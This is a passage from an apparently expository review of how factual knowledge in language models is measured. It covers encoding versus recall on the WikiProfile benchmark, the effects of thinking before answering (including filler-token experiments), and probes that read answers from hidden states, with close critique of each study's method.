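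A multiple-choice question supplies the name that the model would otherwise have to produce. One reverse question about the bassist Paterson lists four bands, including Love and Money. A model that had stored only the link from the band to Paterson could use it to choose correctly. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored a link from Paterson to the band.

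The wrong options also differ between the two directions. One wrong answer to the reverse question is Friends Again, which the question names as the other musicians' former band, so a model can rule it out without any knowledge of Paterson. The wrong answers to the direct question include James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who did help form Love and Money. A model can reject them only by recalling what they played or inferring from the question that they came from Friends Again.

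GPT-4.1 passes slightly fewer direct questions when given four answer options than when given none, so some of the wrong options must mislead it. If the wrong options for reverse questions are generally easier to reject, that would help explain why models do so well on those questions.

Calderon and colleagues checked the open answers in two further ways. They included facts that the models had not encoded, and they separately compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. Reverse questions remained harder in both checks, so the choice of facts or the type of answer is unlikely to have caused the difference. The checks don't establish whether the weights stored the answers that the models failed to give to reverse questions.

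In another WikiProfile question, the model must name the district in Pakistan's Lahore Division that has an area of 3,995 square kilometers. A model may fail to answer "Kasur" even if it can give Kasur's area. It may not matter much to a user whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to recall it. But counting every such failure as a recall failure assumes that the model has stored what it needs to answer, which is what an estimate of its stored knowledge is supposed to test.

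### Rare facts and larger models

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least and most visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. Page views are an imperfect measure of how often a fact occurs in training text, but they're available for every page. The recall columns cover only encoded facts and exclude thinking.

| Model | Encoded: most visited | Encoded: least visited | Recalled: most visited | Recalled: least visited |
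|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 99.3% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | 91.8% | 78.7% | 59.2% |

For GPT-5, the gap between popular and rare facts is about eight points in encoding and 25 points in recall. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. This challenges the usual explanation that models make mistakes about obscure subjects because they never learned enough about them.

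*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned commentary on the study, accepts that testing storage leniently and recall strictly guarantees some gap. It argues that the pattern is more trustworthy than the gap's size, because if the definitions were responsible for the pattern, popular and rare facts should differ by about the same amount in both tests.

That reasoning is wrong because the definitions alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model passes each question independently, with probability 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones, whether the question tests encoding or recall.

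| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes any one question | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| Encoded: passes at least one of two | 99.8% | 97.8% | 2.0 points |
| Known: passes all four | 81.5% | 52.2% | 29.3 points |

The model is ten points worse on rare facts for every kind of question. The lenient rule reduces that difference to two points, and the strict rule increases it to 29.

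Rarity affects GPT-5's encoding of facts more than its recall when the two are compared by failure rate. The model fails to encode 1.6% of popular facts and 9.3% of rare ones, about a sixfold increase. Among the facts it does encode, it fails to recall 22.2% of popular ones and 47.1% of rare ones, about a twofold increase. The recall difference is larger in percentage points, partly because encoding is so close to 100% that it has little room to vary.

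The data still support the narrower claim that a model may have stored an obscure fact even when it gets a question about it wrong. GPT-5 has encoded about 43% of the rare facts but can't recall them without thinking, while it hasn't encoded 9.3%. Even if three quarters of those recall failures came from the strict rule, the rest would slightly outnumber the encoding failures.

The commentary's other argument concerns model size. As the Gemma3 models grow, recall failures make up an increasing share of their errors. But this too would happen if a model simply became better at every question. With independent answers and a pass probability of $p$, the share of unknown facts that count as encoded is

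$$1 - (1-p)^2,$$

which rises from 75% when $p$ is 0.5 to 99% when $p$ is 0.9. Better evidence that the encoding label picks out something real is that thinking recovers a much larger share of unrecalled facts when the model has encoded them.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The encoding rate would also be too high if models could work out answers from the passage, as BERT may have done with Cao and colleagues' masked passages. WikiProfile's passages never contain the answer, but they give more clues than the recall questions. For example, the Love and Money passage names the three other founders and their instruments, while the direct question mentions only their former band.

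Calderon and colleagues tried to keep guessable answers out of their benchmark. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro choose names, dates and other items from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and told it to reject any that a reader could predict without knowing the fact. In one example from the instructions, "South Africa" is too easy to guess after a mention of an airline based in Johannesburg. In another, "Iran" is too easy after a passage that gives the Strait of Hormuz's name in Persian. Three further checks by the model reduced the candidates from 33,709 to 12,031.

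However, the same instructions require the passage to point to one answer, and a passage that does this well can also make the answer easy to guess. Some of the examples listed as acceptable in the instructions have this problem. One passage introduces Mark Collie as an American country singer and says that sixteen of his singles have charted on ___. The expected answer is "Hot Country Songs", *Billboard*'s country chart. A model could give this answer without having stored anything about Collie.

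Another approved passage describes an ancient stadium in Athens that fell out of use and, after refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of ___. The answer is the first modern Olympics. According to the instructions, the location is a hint, but the question is still hard enough. A model that knows where the first modern Olympics took place could probably answer it without recognizing the stadium. These examples come from articles that Calderon and colleagues kept out of the final benchmark, so they show what the filter was meant to accept, but not how many guessable facts the benchmark contains.

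Gemma3-1B, the smallest model, received the same passages and encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the text to a model of that size. But a larger model can infer more from the same clues because it knows more about charts, awards and related people. The rise from Gemma3-1B to GPT-5 could therefore include better inference as well as more stored facts. With thinking turned off, a model can't write out its reasoning, but it can still make an educated guess.

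The 95–98% rate also covers only facts from the opening text of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to include in training data and other websites often repeat. The rate may be much lower for facts from deep inside an article or from documents that appear only once in the training text. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because they wanted facts that models had probably encountered, so their result is not an estimate of how much of all written knowledge a model has stored.

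A tester could measure guessing in WikiProfile by replacing the subject's name with an invented one, as with BERT's masked passages. In the Love and Money example, the tester would also have to change the other musicians' names, because a model might have stored a link between them and Paterson. Google Research's *Datasets* page lists WikiProfile with all 21,500 questions, so outside researchers could run this control. They could also score each encoding task separately and compare it with a single direct question, which would remove most of the difference between the two rules.

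## Why writing before answering recovers more facts

Many current models write out their thinking before they give a final answer. This helps on hard math problems because the model can write down one step and build on it in the next. It can also help on factual questions, even though these often have no steps and seem to require only recall. When asked "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?", Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the wrong year, 2019, with thinking turned off and the right one, 2018, with thinking turned on. The weights are the same both times, so this is an elicitation gap in which the model itself writes the added text.

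### The same models with thinking on and off

The Pennington example comes from *Thinking to Recall* by Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026). They tested three models that let the user switch thinking on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified (a corrected subset of SimpleQA) and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions set covers four relations with many possible answers: the maker of a product, a musician's label, the author of a work and a person's spouse. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode.

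Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If $c$ of the $n$ answers to a question are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. If 5 of 100 answers are right, pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is about 42% and pass@100 is 100%. The reported score is the average over all questions.

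Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass@1 rose from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions. The advantage was often larger with more samples. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking lets models recall answers that are practically out of reach without it.

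The results for large $k$ have the same weakness as an any-prompt oracle. If thinking makes a model's answers more varied, 100 attempts are more likely to include a correct guess. Choosing relations with many possible answers reduces this problem, but the study has no guessing baseline. The rise in pass@1 is more convincing because each attempt is scored separately, so trying more answers doesn't raise the score by itself.

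To summarize each model's gain in one number, they average the relative improvement over all values of $k$ up to 100, weighting each by $k$:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1 \right).$$

Here $A_k$ is pass@k with thinking on, $B_k$ is pass@k with thinking off, and 5,050 is the sum of the weights.

About three quarters of this measure's weight falls on values of $k$ above 50. Weaker models gain more on it, which Gekhman and colleagues attribute to knowledge that those models store but recall poorly. Some of the difference arises because the measure uses relative improvement, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% improvement, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only 20%.

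Breaking questions into steps doesn't seem to explain the gains. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking didn't clearly help more on the questions labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning. But there were few such questions, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### Repeating "Let me think."

The content of the thinking may not matter. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so even meaningless text gives it more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash think, replaced its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again.

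| What comes before the answer | SimpleQA Verified, pass@1 | EntityQuestions, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (thinking off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Real thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Real thinking that states facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Real thinking that states only correct facts | 31.3 | 59.8 |

The last three rows omit 25 SimpleQA Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions questions, so they aren't exactly comparable with the first two. Even so, the filler clearly produces most of the gain in pass@1. It falls further behind real thinking on $\Omega$, which depends mainly on scores with many attempts.

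The filler might have helped only because it put the model in thinking mode, which its developer may have trained more heavily. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues also tried a single "Let me think." Repeating the phrase worked better, so the extra length matters. In the Pennington example, the real thinking only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't run. Both this thinking and the long filler led the model to answer 2018, but the single phrase didn't.

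On SimpleQA Verified, the gain from filler grew until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, then shrank at 4,096 and beyond. The effect may depend on training. Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies of prompted reasoning found no benefit from filler. Jang and colleagues put 30 tokens of unrelated text before their requests for invented capitals, and Pythia-410M still failed on the same forms as before. This doesn't contradict the Gemini result, because Pythia wasn't trained to think and 30 tokens is short.

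### Supplying the facts without the thinking

With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash often lists related facts before answering a simple question. When asked for the 10th king of Nepal, it names all ten kings in order and correctly answers Birendra. With thinking off, it answers Jitari Malla. Gekhman and colleagues call this effect "factual priming" because they think recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall.

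They tested the idea by keeping only the facts from the thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted every complete factual statement, leaving out search plans and isolated names, and Flash removed statements that only repeated the question. Flash then answered with thinking off and the remaining facts in its prompt. For comparison, it also answered with a prompt of similar length that repeated "There is no factual information in the context."

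The short list of facts did much better than the filler and recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. It did even better when thinking mode was on and the list replaced the thinking text. On EntityQuestions, the list did as well as the full thinking text.

Because the facts may contain the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. It did this once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, in case they differed. For example, it had to remove the statement that Birendra was the 10th king but could keep a statement that mentioned him in an unrelated context.

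This filter is fairly permissive, because seeing the right name anywhere could make the model more likely to give it. Gekhman and colleagues also removed every fact that mentioned the answer, including more specific or more general versions of it. The score fell but stayed well above the filler's, so mentions of the answer explain only part of the gain.

Neither filter removes indirect clues. When it wrote filler instead of facts, the model named Nepal's seventh king. A list of the first nine kings rules that answer out, so the model may have reached the correct answer, Birendra, partly by elimination, though it still had to supply his name from its weights. A model may also write some facts after it has settled on an answer, and those facts could describe the answer without naming it.

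### Invented facts and wrong answers

The related facts can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one with a search engine. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when the thinking contained only correct facts and 26.4% of the time when it contained at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so they also compared the two groups within each question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, and they read a slope below 1 as a sign that false facts make correct answers less likely. This is weak evidence on its own because some of the rates come from as few as ten samples, and that much noise would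 flatten the line even if false facts had no effect. The checker was also told to call a fact incorrect if it found no supporting evidence, so it may have mislabeled some true but obscure facts.

Keeping only the samples with correct facts raised pass@1 by about three points on each set, as the table shows. This filtering simulates what a better-trained model might do. It is less useful as a practical method, because a user who could search for every intermediate fact could usually just look up the answer.

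### What thinking recovers in WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking helps more with facts that a model has encoded. The profile percentages for WikiProfile give the share of unrecalled facts that each model came to know with thinking:

| Model | Source of the thinking | Encoded facts recovered | Other facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Training | 64% | 17% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Training | 58% | 16% |
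| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 34% | 7% |
| Gemma3-27B | Prompt | 21% | 2% |

Across the models trained to think, the share is 40–65% for encoded facts. For the other models, it is 5–20% in the paper's text and 5–15% in Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary. The figures for facts that weren't encoded rest on very few cases. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts and came to know roughly six of them.

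The recovery rates slightly overstate the net benefit of thinking, because a model sometimes gets a fact right without thinking but wrong with it. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to think before answering, so some of its recovery may only make up for the handicap of answering without thinking.

Calderon and colleagues say that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. For encoded facts, it raises Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. But without thinking, the model fails on more of the rare facts. Thinking recovers a little over half of those failures and roughly 70% of the failures on popular facts, so by this measure it works better on popular facts. For GPT-5, thinking adds 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, recovering a little over 70% of the failures in each case.

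### Recall, inference or better guesses

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the gains. Thinking could make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It could let the model work out the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model recall an answer it has stored.

To test for luck, the researchers counted how many questions each model got right in at least a given fraction of its eight samples. More varied answers could explain why a model goes from no correct samples on a question to two out of eight, but not a rise in the number of questions with seven or eight correct samples. Thinking increased both occasional and consistent successes for GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and most of the other models trained to think. For the three larger Gemma3 models, which think only when prompted, it produced more occasional successes but fewer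 consistent ones, so luck remains a plausible explanation for those models.

Consistent answers could still be guesses, because thinking first might make a model give its most likely guess more often. If that were the main effect, taking the most common of many direct answers should help about as much. Yang and colleagues did this with 32 direct answers from each of three open models and found only marginal gains. Prompting the same models to reason first helped more, though not consistently.

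Inference is harder to separate from recall. Calderon and colleagues argue that WikiProfile's questions need only one fact, and that thinking mostly helps with encoded facts. But they test encoding by giving the model a passage of related facts, and thinking often produces similar text. If the model infers an answer from the passage, the fact counts as encoded, and the model may later make the same inference from facts it writes itself. Thinking would then help mostly with encoded facts even if the model never recalled the answer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that dependence on encoding doesn't by itself rule out inference.

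The filler results are clearer evidence of recall, because "Let me think." contains no facts to reason from. The model could still infer an answer without writing out its reasoning, but that is unlikely to explain many correct answers about who someone married.

An argument from information theory supports this reading. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, consider arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from general patterns. Thinking only processes what the question and the weights already contain, so it can't add information about such a fact. If thinking reliably produces the right spouse for many obscure people, the weights must have held that information in some form.

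The gain from thinking is therefore good evidence that the model has stored a fact when the answer is arbitrary and the model gives it consistently. When related facts narrow the choice, as with the kings of Nepal, part of the gain comes from inference. Neither study measures how much of the total gain comes from stored facts and how much from inference.

### Thinking for longer

Zhao and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, with different amounts of thinking. More thinking didn't consistently improve accuracy. The model o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many thinking tokens, but its scores barely changed. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA as their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they gained nothing more at 2,048. Zhao and colleagues note that some thinking can still be better than none, so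 their result is compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' findings.

Longer thinking often produced more wrong answers, mainly because models declined fewer questions. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. In one case it first suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year. A tester who counts only correct answers would miss these extra errors.

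### Training models to recall

Models may not use thinking for recall as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised scores on factual questions by 0.8 points on average, even though the four models they tested think by default. The instruction didn't consistently help on math, which developers usually train such models to reason about.

When Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, its average thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and the quality of the thinking didn't visibly improve. In many of the newly correct cases, the model simply stated the right answer earlier. They suggest that it sometimes just guesses better. On SimpleQA, its score under the lenient measure rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant.

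Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to answer without thinking, and this also beat prompted reasoning in all nine model-dataset combinations tested. On Natural Questions, a trained model did as well with one or two samples as the original did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples, most of the difference disappeared. The training therefore mainly raised the probability of answers the original model could already produce occasionally. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the advantage of thinking often grew with the number of samples. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish that thinking reaches facts that such training can't.

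Writing might also help because a model that restates a question in its own words sometimes arrives at a form close to the one in which it learned the fact. When Jang and colleagues' small model had learned invented capitals only as statements, changing the ending of "- Capital of X:" from a colon to "is" raised its accuracy from 0.2% to 81.4%. They didn't test thinking before answering, though.

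In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write connecting facts before answering. Their prompts also included retrieved facts, and most of their training and test sets required several steps, so the gains don't measure recall alone.

Rewarding only the final answer also reinforces false statements in the text before it. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take it back, and still be rewarded for correctly naming Everest as the highest mountain. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the error. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked such statements in six open models by turning each one into a multiple-choice question with the false fact among the options. After training, the models chose false facts from rewarded answers 4.83 percentage points more often, compared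 with a rise of only 0.17 points for false facts from questions outside the training set.

After the training step that reinforced the rewarded false facts, the model became more likely to generate them as well as to choose them from a list. The others showed no comparable increase in generation probability. Generation is a separate test because a model that chooses a false fact from a list wouldn't necessarily state it unprompted.

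In *Thinking to recall*, a summary of the earlier study, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) propose rewarding models for factually supported intermediate steps. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that such a reward would have to penalize false statements even when the model corrects them. In their trivia tests, the models memorized retracted falsehoods almost exactly as strongly as those they didn't retract.

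## Reading answers from a model's internal states

The methods so far test a model through its output. Researchers can also examine its hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token at each layer before it produces any output. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these vectors whether an answer is correct. If the probe identifies correct answers better than the model's own probabilities do, the model may contain facts that its output doesn't reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. In three open models, their probes measured 40% more knowledge on average than the best output-based score.

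### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with right answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $W$, a scoring method $S$ gets

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,w)\big).$$

The metric is the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The full definition also averages over every wording of the question, but the experiment used only one wording to save computation.

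Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each answered about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on the same four relations as *Thinking to Recall*: spouses, product makers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because their answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had a larger model grade them. For 64% of the questions, the samples didn't include the listed answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

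The study compared three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with one internal score. The first external score is the probability that the model produces the answer, and the second adjusts that probability for the answer's length. The third is the probability that the model responds "correct" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results.

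One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table gives Gemma's scores for four of the six candidates the paper shows.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "correct" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
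| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives four pairs. Ranking answers by the probability of producing them orders only one pair correctly, Volvo above BMW Group, so $K_q$ is 0.25. Asking the model also gives 0.25, because it ranks Volvo Buses above BMW but level with BMW Group. The probe orders all four pairs correctly and scores 1. With all six candidates, the three methods score 0.375, 0.625 and 1.

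The probe gives every candidate less than 50%, so a true-or-false test would label them all false, but $K_q$ depends only on how the candidates are ranked. Both right answers also repeat the word "Volvo" from the question, so a probe that had only learned to favor such answers would rank these four perfectly too.

### The size of the gap

The probe beat the best external score for every model and relation, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. The 40% difference is relative, so it would correspond to a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The relative difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

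Of the three external scores Gekhman and colleagues tried, asking the model to judge an answer was always the best. A tester can therefore recover much of what a model fails to produce by proposing the answer and asking the model to judge it, and the 40% is what the probe adds beyond that. But the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and a better one than these three could shrink the gap.

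Choosing answers with the probe improved accuracy much less. The models got 21.2% of the questions right when they generated the most probable token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained only one point, from 22.7% to 23.7%, which is possible because a method can order most pairs of answers correctly and still rank a wrong answer first.

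### Right answers that never appear

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the listed answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the listed answer a probability below 1%. In the Volvo example, Gemma produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

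Luck probably doesn't explain most of these cases. The paper's counts imply that the spouse questions averaged more than 200 different candidates each, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first. When Gekhman and colleagues added the listed answers that were missing from the samples and used the probe to choose, accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. A user would need the answer key to do this, as with an any-prompt oracle.

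However, the added answers could stand out because they come from a database, while the wrong candidates come from the model. In the probe's training examples, too, every right answer matches the database's wording, and the wrong answers are sampled at a setting that makes unusual output more likely. A probe could therefore learn to recognize a tidy database name. Gekhman and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would do given only the text of the answers.

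### What a probe can learn from its labels

OptiPrompt raised the same kind of doubt, since a trained prompt can pick up regularities even from a network with random weights. A linear probe has a similar capacity. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that a probe for a seven-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights, close to the 3,840 adjustable numbers in a five-vector OptiPrompt. If certain record labels are often the correct answer in the training questions, a probe could learn to rank those labels first for any musician.

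Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. "Cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. No grammatical information in the vectors can help with this control task, so the probe has to memorize the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is

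$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn nearly any labeling of the words.

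*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. The model's vectors also carry information about which word they represent, which makes memorizing the labels easier. Selectivity therefore depends on the model as well as the probe.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from different points in a model's reasoning. Earlier points are more likely to lead to success, so one control shuffles the success labels among states at the same point, which keeps position from helping the probes. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

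### What Gekhman and colleagues did about it

Gekhman and colleagues report no control task, but their design removes several shortcuts. They kept test questions out of the training set, and for marriages they also excluded training questions about anyone who was the answer to a test question. Because $K_q$ compares answers to the same question, a probe cannot raise its score by recognizing that a question is easy.

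They also chose the training examples with this in mind. If a probe learned from every answer a model gave, most right answers would come from questions on subjects familiar to the model and most wrong ones from questions on unfamiliar subjects, so the probe might learn to detect familiarity. They therefore trained the probe mainly on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had also given to the same question. They used the model's own wrong answers because invented ones might be so improbable that the probe would learn to measure probability instead of correctness.

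These steps don't stop a probe from learning which answers are common. A suitable control would randomly label each answer "right" or "wrong" and keep that label the same across questions. A probe could memorize the labels for record companies, because the same companies recur across questions, but it could hardly do this for spouses, who don't recur. If the probe did nearly as well on this control as on the real task, its ranking of record companies would be poor evidence of stored facts.

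### Relations and datasets the probe has not seen

A probe that had only memorized common answers would fail on a new relation with different answers, but *Inside-Out* doesn't test its probes on relations they weren't trained on. Its main probe was trained on all four relations together. Early experiments with a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions, but each probe was still tested on the same relation it was trained on.

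Other studies have tested probes on new relations, usually with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 at chance and resembles $K_q$, except that the two answers can come from different questions.

Wu and Wei trained probes on true and false statements covering 37 Wikidata relations and tested the probes on relations held out of training. With a million training labels, AUROC rose from 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.944 for the largest (72 billion). Their probe is more powerful than a linear one and reads every layer. Some of the false statements are also easy to reject, such as one that puts an Indian politician in the Nazi party. Wu and Wei don't compare the probes with the models' own outputs.

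A probe for outdated answers also transferred well to new relations. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.785 on 14 new relations for a probe trained on only four. Training on 17 relations and testing on the one left out raised the AUROC by just 0.022.

Probes can transfer much less well to a different set of questions. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on TriviaQA alone for three models of two to three billion parameters. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and had the probe predict whether that word was accurate. A right answer followed by "False" gets the same label as a wrong answer followed by "True", so neither the answer's length or style nor the added word can predict the label by itself.

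The probes with hidden layers reached 0.69 to 0.76 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. They usually transferred better than probes trained on ordinary right-or-wrong labels, as expected if ordinary probes rely partly on clues in the answers. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. On PopQA, the best linear probe for Gemma reached only 0.56, and two others did no better than chance. These weak results are relevant to *Inside-Out*, which used a linear probe, although on larger models.

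Probes therefore pick up something that carries over to new relations. This doesn't show that the 40% gap would too, because these studies don't measure whether the probe still beats the best external score on those relations. Nobody seems to have repeated the full *Inside-Out* comparison with a relation left out of training.

### Whether the output already contains the signal

Several recent studies find little in hidden states that a tester couldn't get from outside the model. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen3 model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 0.887. The model always scored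 "yes" higher, but raising the difference required to count as a "yes" increased its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the gap was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the score difference.

Villuri and colleagues, who tested only logic and maze puzzles, conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. A badly placed cutoff can't explain the *Inside-Out* gap, though, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change $K_q$. Gekhman and colleagues' third external score already compares the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", and the probe still did better than this score on facts.

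Their other criticism is harder to dismiss. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. Short names offer fewer clues than written conclusions, but *Inside-Out* has no baseline that uses only visible features.

The measured advantage of using hidden states also depends on the baseline. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers over 50 examples and used the result to choose among multiple-choice answers. On factual benchmarks, this beat their main baseline, choosing by the answers' probabilities, by up to 32 points. In *Inside-Out*, asking the model whether an answer was correct always did better than using its probability of producing the answer, so the advantage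 might be smaller against that baseline.

Hidden states bring smaller gains when added to other evidence. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds that they raise the AUROC of output-based signals by 0.002 to 0.06. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improve predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which is within the noise. But both studies predict errors across many questions, where recognizing a hard question already helps. *Inside-Out* removes that advantage by comparing answers to the same question, so hidden states could add more there.

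Cheang and colleagues found that probes mostly detect whether an answer comes from a learned association with the subject. With Llama-3-8B, their best probe separated right answers from wrong ones that depended little on the subject's name with an AUROC of 0.93. For wrong answers that depended strongly on the name, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the AUROC was only 0.69. The answer's probability did worse in both cases, at 0.86 and 0.49. Hidden states therefore add some information beyond the answer's probability, but a probe can still classify a wrong answer as correct when it is strongly associated with the subject.

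### Hidden, or asked for in the wrong way

Even if the probe reads stored facts, the right prompt or context might also bring them out, according to Calderon and colleagues, whose team includes three of the *Inside-Out* researchers. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question, but always with the same prompt, which worded the question one way, included no examples or passage, and told the model to return only the answer. They acknowledge that a more carefully written instruction might have done much better.

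Other results make this plausible. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, better prompt wording and solved examples raised Llama3-8B's scores, and thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on the same four relations. Neither experiment tested the facts that the *Inside-Out* models never produced, so those facts might still be unusually hard to recall.

The two readings agree that the model has stored the fact but differ on whether a prompt can get the model to produce it. A tester could take the 7.2% of questions where the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never produced it, and ask them again in many wordings and with the Wikipedia text that precedes the fact. If the model then named the right person or company, the original prompt would have caused the failure. If it still failed, the model might be able to recognize the fact but not produce it, or the probe might have ranked the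 answer first for some reason other than stored knowledge.

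## What high and low scores can be used to claim

People usually run a factual test to support a claim, such as that one model knows more than another or that a model doesn't know something at all. The elicitation gap complicates both claims.

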